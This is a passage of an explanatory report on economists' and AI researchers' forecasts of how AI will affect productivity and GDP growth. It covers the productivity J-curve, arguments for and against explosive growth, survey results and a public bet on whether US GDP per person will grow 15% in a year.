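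The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a point a year. That is close to Blanchard's figure, but they expected output to rise by only 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would come from producing with fewer people, which reflects Blanchard's distinction between productivity and output. The effect on the whole economy could be larger if those people found productive work elsewhere, since the executives were describing only their own firms.

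As Syverson warned in the late 2025 poll, official statistics may also understate early gains and overstate later ones, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 95. The five have created something valuable, but statisticians largely do not count reorganisation and training as output, so productivity appears to fall by 5%. Once the new process is ready, all 100 workers return to production and make 110 units. Productivity then appears to rise by almost 16%, from 95 to 110 units, although the true improvement over the starting point is 10%.

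If firms are making such uncounted investments, low productivity figures are therefore weaker evidence against optimistic forecasts than they seem. This does not show that large gains are coming, because a technology that never produced gains would also lower measured productivity while firms were trying to adopt it.

US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the increase probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They judge AI's own effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms were still using AI lightly or not at all. A small effect at that stage is consistent with Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year, which would be almost impossible to detect in national data, but it is also consistent with a slow start to a much larger effect. The Federal Reserve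 economists, however, think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may pick up over the next several years as more data centres open and firms learn to use the technology better.

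## How do economists' expectations compare with forecasts of explosive growth?

Explosive growth usually means 30% a year or more. Potlogea and Ho, of the research institute Epoch AI, use that threshold for gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Both 30% and the 10% at which double-digit growth starts are many times larger than the half point a year that Blanchard named, and well above the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

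### Who expects double-digit growth?

The best-known forecasts of this size come from people who work on AI, and Moll and Imas quote three of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could see growth of "30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to include "economic doublings" when picturing the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase could also describe slower growth, since three doublings in a decade require only about 23% a year.

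None of these quotations includes a probability, but both participants in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, gave one. The believer put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. The sceptic put it at 10–20%, mostly at the low end of explosive, and pointed out that even growth of 20% a year for ten years would produce about 90 years of ordinary progress in a decade.

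*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 2.8, and the other two are 18 and 30. The 18-point estimate comes from simulations by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and wages fall by about 85%. The 30-point estimate comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, which reaches that rate by 2035 on its default settings.

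Neither number is quite a forecast. Cunningham records that Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30% a year over the coming decade. GATE also assumes a planner who invests whatever amount is best for households in the long run, which for 2025 meant about $25 trillion in AI. Actual capital investments by five of the largest American technology companies totaled about $450 billion that year.

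In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) get double-digit growth only in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth then reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That growth rate is much higher than the 2.1 points a year that the task-based formula gives for the same scenario, partly because 15% is the rate at the end of the period and partly because the full model also includes innovation.

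### How growth could become explosive

In the standard textbook model, a shortage of workers limits growth:

output = A × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

Here A is the level of technology and α is about one third. If firms double their capital without hiring anyone, output rises by only 26%, because the same number of people must run twice as many machines.

The argument for explosive growth begins with the premise that AI can replace people in nearly all work. The next premise is that firms can copy AI workers and multiply them like capital, so that, as Moll and Imas explain, a shortage of labour no longer holds back growth. The workforce then grows along with the capital stock, and doubling capital doubles output. The growth rate becomes:

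growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital) − share of capital that wears out

Suppose a $50,000 machine does the work of an employee who produces $50,000 a year, so a dollar of capital yields a dollar of output each year. If the economy invests a quarter of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, it grows by 20% a year without further improvement in technology. If 20% wears out, which is plausible for computer chips, it grows by only 5%. Even if AI workers can do everything, growth therefore depends heavily on their price and lifespan.

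The last premise is that AI speeds up research. More output pays for more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise output again. This loop accelerates only if new ideas don't become too hard to find. Suppose better technology makes AI researchers proportionally more productive. Each doubling of technology then takes less time than the last if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the level of technology, and more time if it less than doubles it. On the podcast Empiricrafting, the economist Basil Halperin called this "fishing out" of ideas a key issue, along with spillovers between industries and the share of research that AI can take over.

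### The bottleneck reply

Moll and Imas accept most of this as theory. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and that a souped-up textbook model with innocent-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. Their objection is that double-digit growth within 10–15 years requires five things to be true at once:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
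- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Automated research makes technology itself improve explosively.

The last condition seems too strict, since the machines in the example above produced 20% growth with no improvement in technology. The spending condition is harder to get around. Moll and Imas expect some work to resist automation, including messy jobs, services that people value because a human provides them, and anything that needs scarce physical inputs. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on what isn't automated.

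How much this limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch towards things that become cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of one task's output raises the relative quantity people buy by only about 5%. If AI makes a share *a* of tasks *x* times as productive and the rest stay unchanged, then, starting from 1:

output = 1 ÷ (a ÷ x + 1 − a)

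If AI makes half of all tasks ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If it makes them unlimitedly productive, output rises only to 2, which is about 7% a year over a decade. In the tenfold case, the automated half's share of spending has already dropped from 50% to 9%, so further improvements there hardly matter. Automating more tasks makes a much bigger difference:

| Share of tasks with unlimited productivity | Output compared with today | Growth per year over 10 years | Growth per year over 15 years |
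|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 5% |
| 80% | 5 times | 17% | 11% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 17% |
| 95% | 20 times | 35% | 22% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 36% |

Raising the share of tasks that AI automates from 90% to 95% doubles output, as does raising it from zero to 50%. As the share approaches 100%, the limit on output disappears. Two people can therefore agree about almost everything AI can do but forecast very different growth, if one expects it to leave a tenth of tasks to humans and the other expects a hundredth.

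The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores what displaced workers do next. If they all moved into the unautomated half and were just as productive there, the supply of those tasks would double. Output would then be four times today's, which means growth of about 15% a year if the change takes a decade. Growth would also be about 15% a year if output only doubled but did so in five years.

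People who expect explosive growth also have answers to the bottleneck argument. In one GATE result that Cunningham quotes, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. On an Epoch AI podcast, one speaker said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks "don't seem to exist in practice so far". This claim is hard to reconcile with Yotzov and colleagues' 2026 survey, in which company executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, although wide adoption can come before heavy use.

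Moll and Imas suspect that many people would give lower forecasts if they thought about the level of income instead of its growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it requires only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The comparison is a useful check on casual forecasts, but it isn't an argument against someone who expects a hundredfold increase.

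### What economists and AI experts forecast in the same survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both sides of this debate the same numerical questions. The final sample in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

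The researchers invited every member of the Clark Center's US panel, along with Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of these well-known economists were in the final sample. Most of the rest worked on growth, technological change or AI. The participants were younger than the economists the researchers had invited and more often European, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and region. The study complements the panel votes because it covers largely different economists.

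Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory.

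AI counted as having a capability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a human. The scenarios did not specify how widely AI would be adopted, so respondents could expect regulation or slow-moving firms to delay the use of even very capable systems.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public 18%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, first across all scenarios and then assuming the rapid one. The "AI experts" group combines AI company staff and policy researchers.

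| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The study's abstract simplifies slightly by giving 2.5% for every group, since the public's figure is 2.4%. Growth had averaged about 2.4% over the previous five years, so the near-term medians imply almost no acceleration, although most official forecasts are even lower.

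*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports two figures for growth in the rapid scenario, which cover different groups. The 3.5% in the institute's summary is the economists' median for 2045–49, while the figure of around 4% in the NBER version's abstract is for "experts" more broadly, including groups with higher forecasts. Both figures already appear in the March 2026 working paper, so the difference doesn't mean that economists became more optimistic between versions.

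The typical AI expert in this survey did not forecast explosive growth. Even in the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median growth forecast was 5.3%, about half the low end of Amodei's range. The researchers randomly selected research and engineering staff within AI companies, so these respondents may represent the industry better than its most quoted figures do. But the sample includes only 27 of them, and people willing to spend eight hours on an economics survey may be unusual.

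Medians also don't show how likely forecasters thought very high or very low growth was. In the rapid scenario, economists typically gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2045–49 would be below 1% and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 7%. The 90th percentile of the AI experts' pooled forecasts reached 10%, where the researchers had capped the figures, and some individual forecasts were well above that. The questions also covered only two five-year periods, so they would miss a burst of growth in the 2030s that had faded by 2045.

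### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and largely agree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reaches the opposite conclusion. It attributes more of the variation in long-run forecasts to disagreement about what would happen within each scenario than to disagreement about how likely each scenario is.

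The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. If that scenario adds about one percentage point to growth, going from the lowest to the highest of these probabilities raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. By contrast, two economists who both give it a 14% chance, but expect growth of 3% and 8% if it happens, would differ by 0.7 points in expected growth.

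This result depends on respondents picturing the same thing when they read the rapid scenario. If an economist imagined a very good chatbot and an engineer imagined millions of tireless AI scientists, their disagreement about AI would look like a disagreement about economics. The researchers think respondents' written explanations support a shared understanding, but they acknowledge this limit. The two conclusions also come from different comparisons. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including those of very optimistic insiders, while the survey compared groups of respondents and found more disagreement within them than between them.

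Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may start from different beliefs about the world in general. Economists in the survey gave explanations that fit this idea. They pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, to ageing populations, and to the time needed to build power plants and data centres. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Someone who thinks AI is fundamentally unlike earlier technologies will give these precedents little weight.

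### Are the surveys out of date?

The Clark Center last polled economists on AI and growth in late 2025, and the institute's survey ended in February 2026. AI has advanced quickly since then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. A speaker on the Epoch AI podcast had said only that it would not be very surprising if AI solved the problem within five years.

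Forecasts of AI capabilities have also changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI's own contribution. That estimate covers only one company and is uncertain, as METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

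In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *Timelines Update*, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still before the survey's 2045–49 period, for which the median economist expected growth of 2.5%.

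Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability, which may well be too low by now, but raising it would not bring their forecasts close to explosive growth. If the median economist became certain of the rapid scenario and changed nothing else, their growth forecast would rise only to 3.3% for 2025–29 and 3.5% for 2045–49. To forecast double-digit growth, economists would have to change their views of how such AI affects the economy, and a mathematical proof is weak evidence about that. In September 2026, Moll and Imas already believed that AI capabilities were exploding, but they still called growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years extremely unlikely.

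### The bet on 15%

In August 2026, Moll and others bet on whether AI would drive explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, under which the fast-growth side wins if real US GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on this, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against it.

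The rise is measured from the previous peak, the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier, which rules out rebounds from recessions. If income per person fell from 100 to 80 and then recovered to 95 within a year, it would have grown by almost 19% without passing the old peak, so the fast-growth side would not win. Official US statistics settle the bet, and only humans count as population, even if statisticians someday include AI systems in their population figures.

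The stakes of $240,000 against $60,000 give four-to-one odds, so the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20%. That side presumably thinks the chance is higher than 20%, while the other thinks it is lower. The fast-growth side might also want better odds because it would win in a booming economy, when it might value the money less. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the blogger sided with Moll but thought both sides were sincere. By November, Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

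Unlike the Clark Center's statements, the bet sets a numerical threshold and can be settled without judging whether AI caused the growth. But it is a poor test of the 4–5% baseline, because Moll would win even if growth reached 12% in 2033, despite having badly underestimated it. The bet also ends two years before GATE's default settings produce 30% growth. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote GATE, has an earlier bet with Ted Sanders, also at four to one, that runs until 2043. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption rises at least 30% above its previous yearly peak in a single year.
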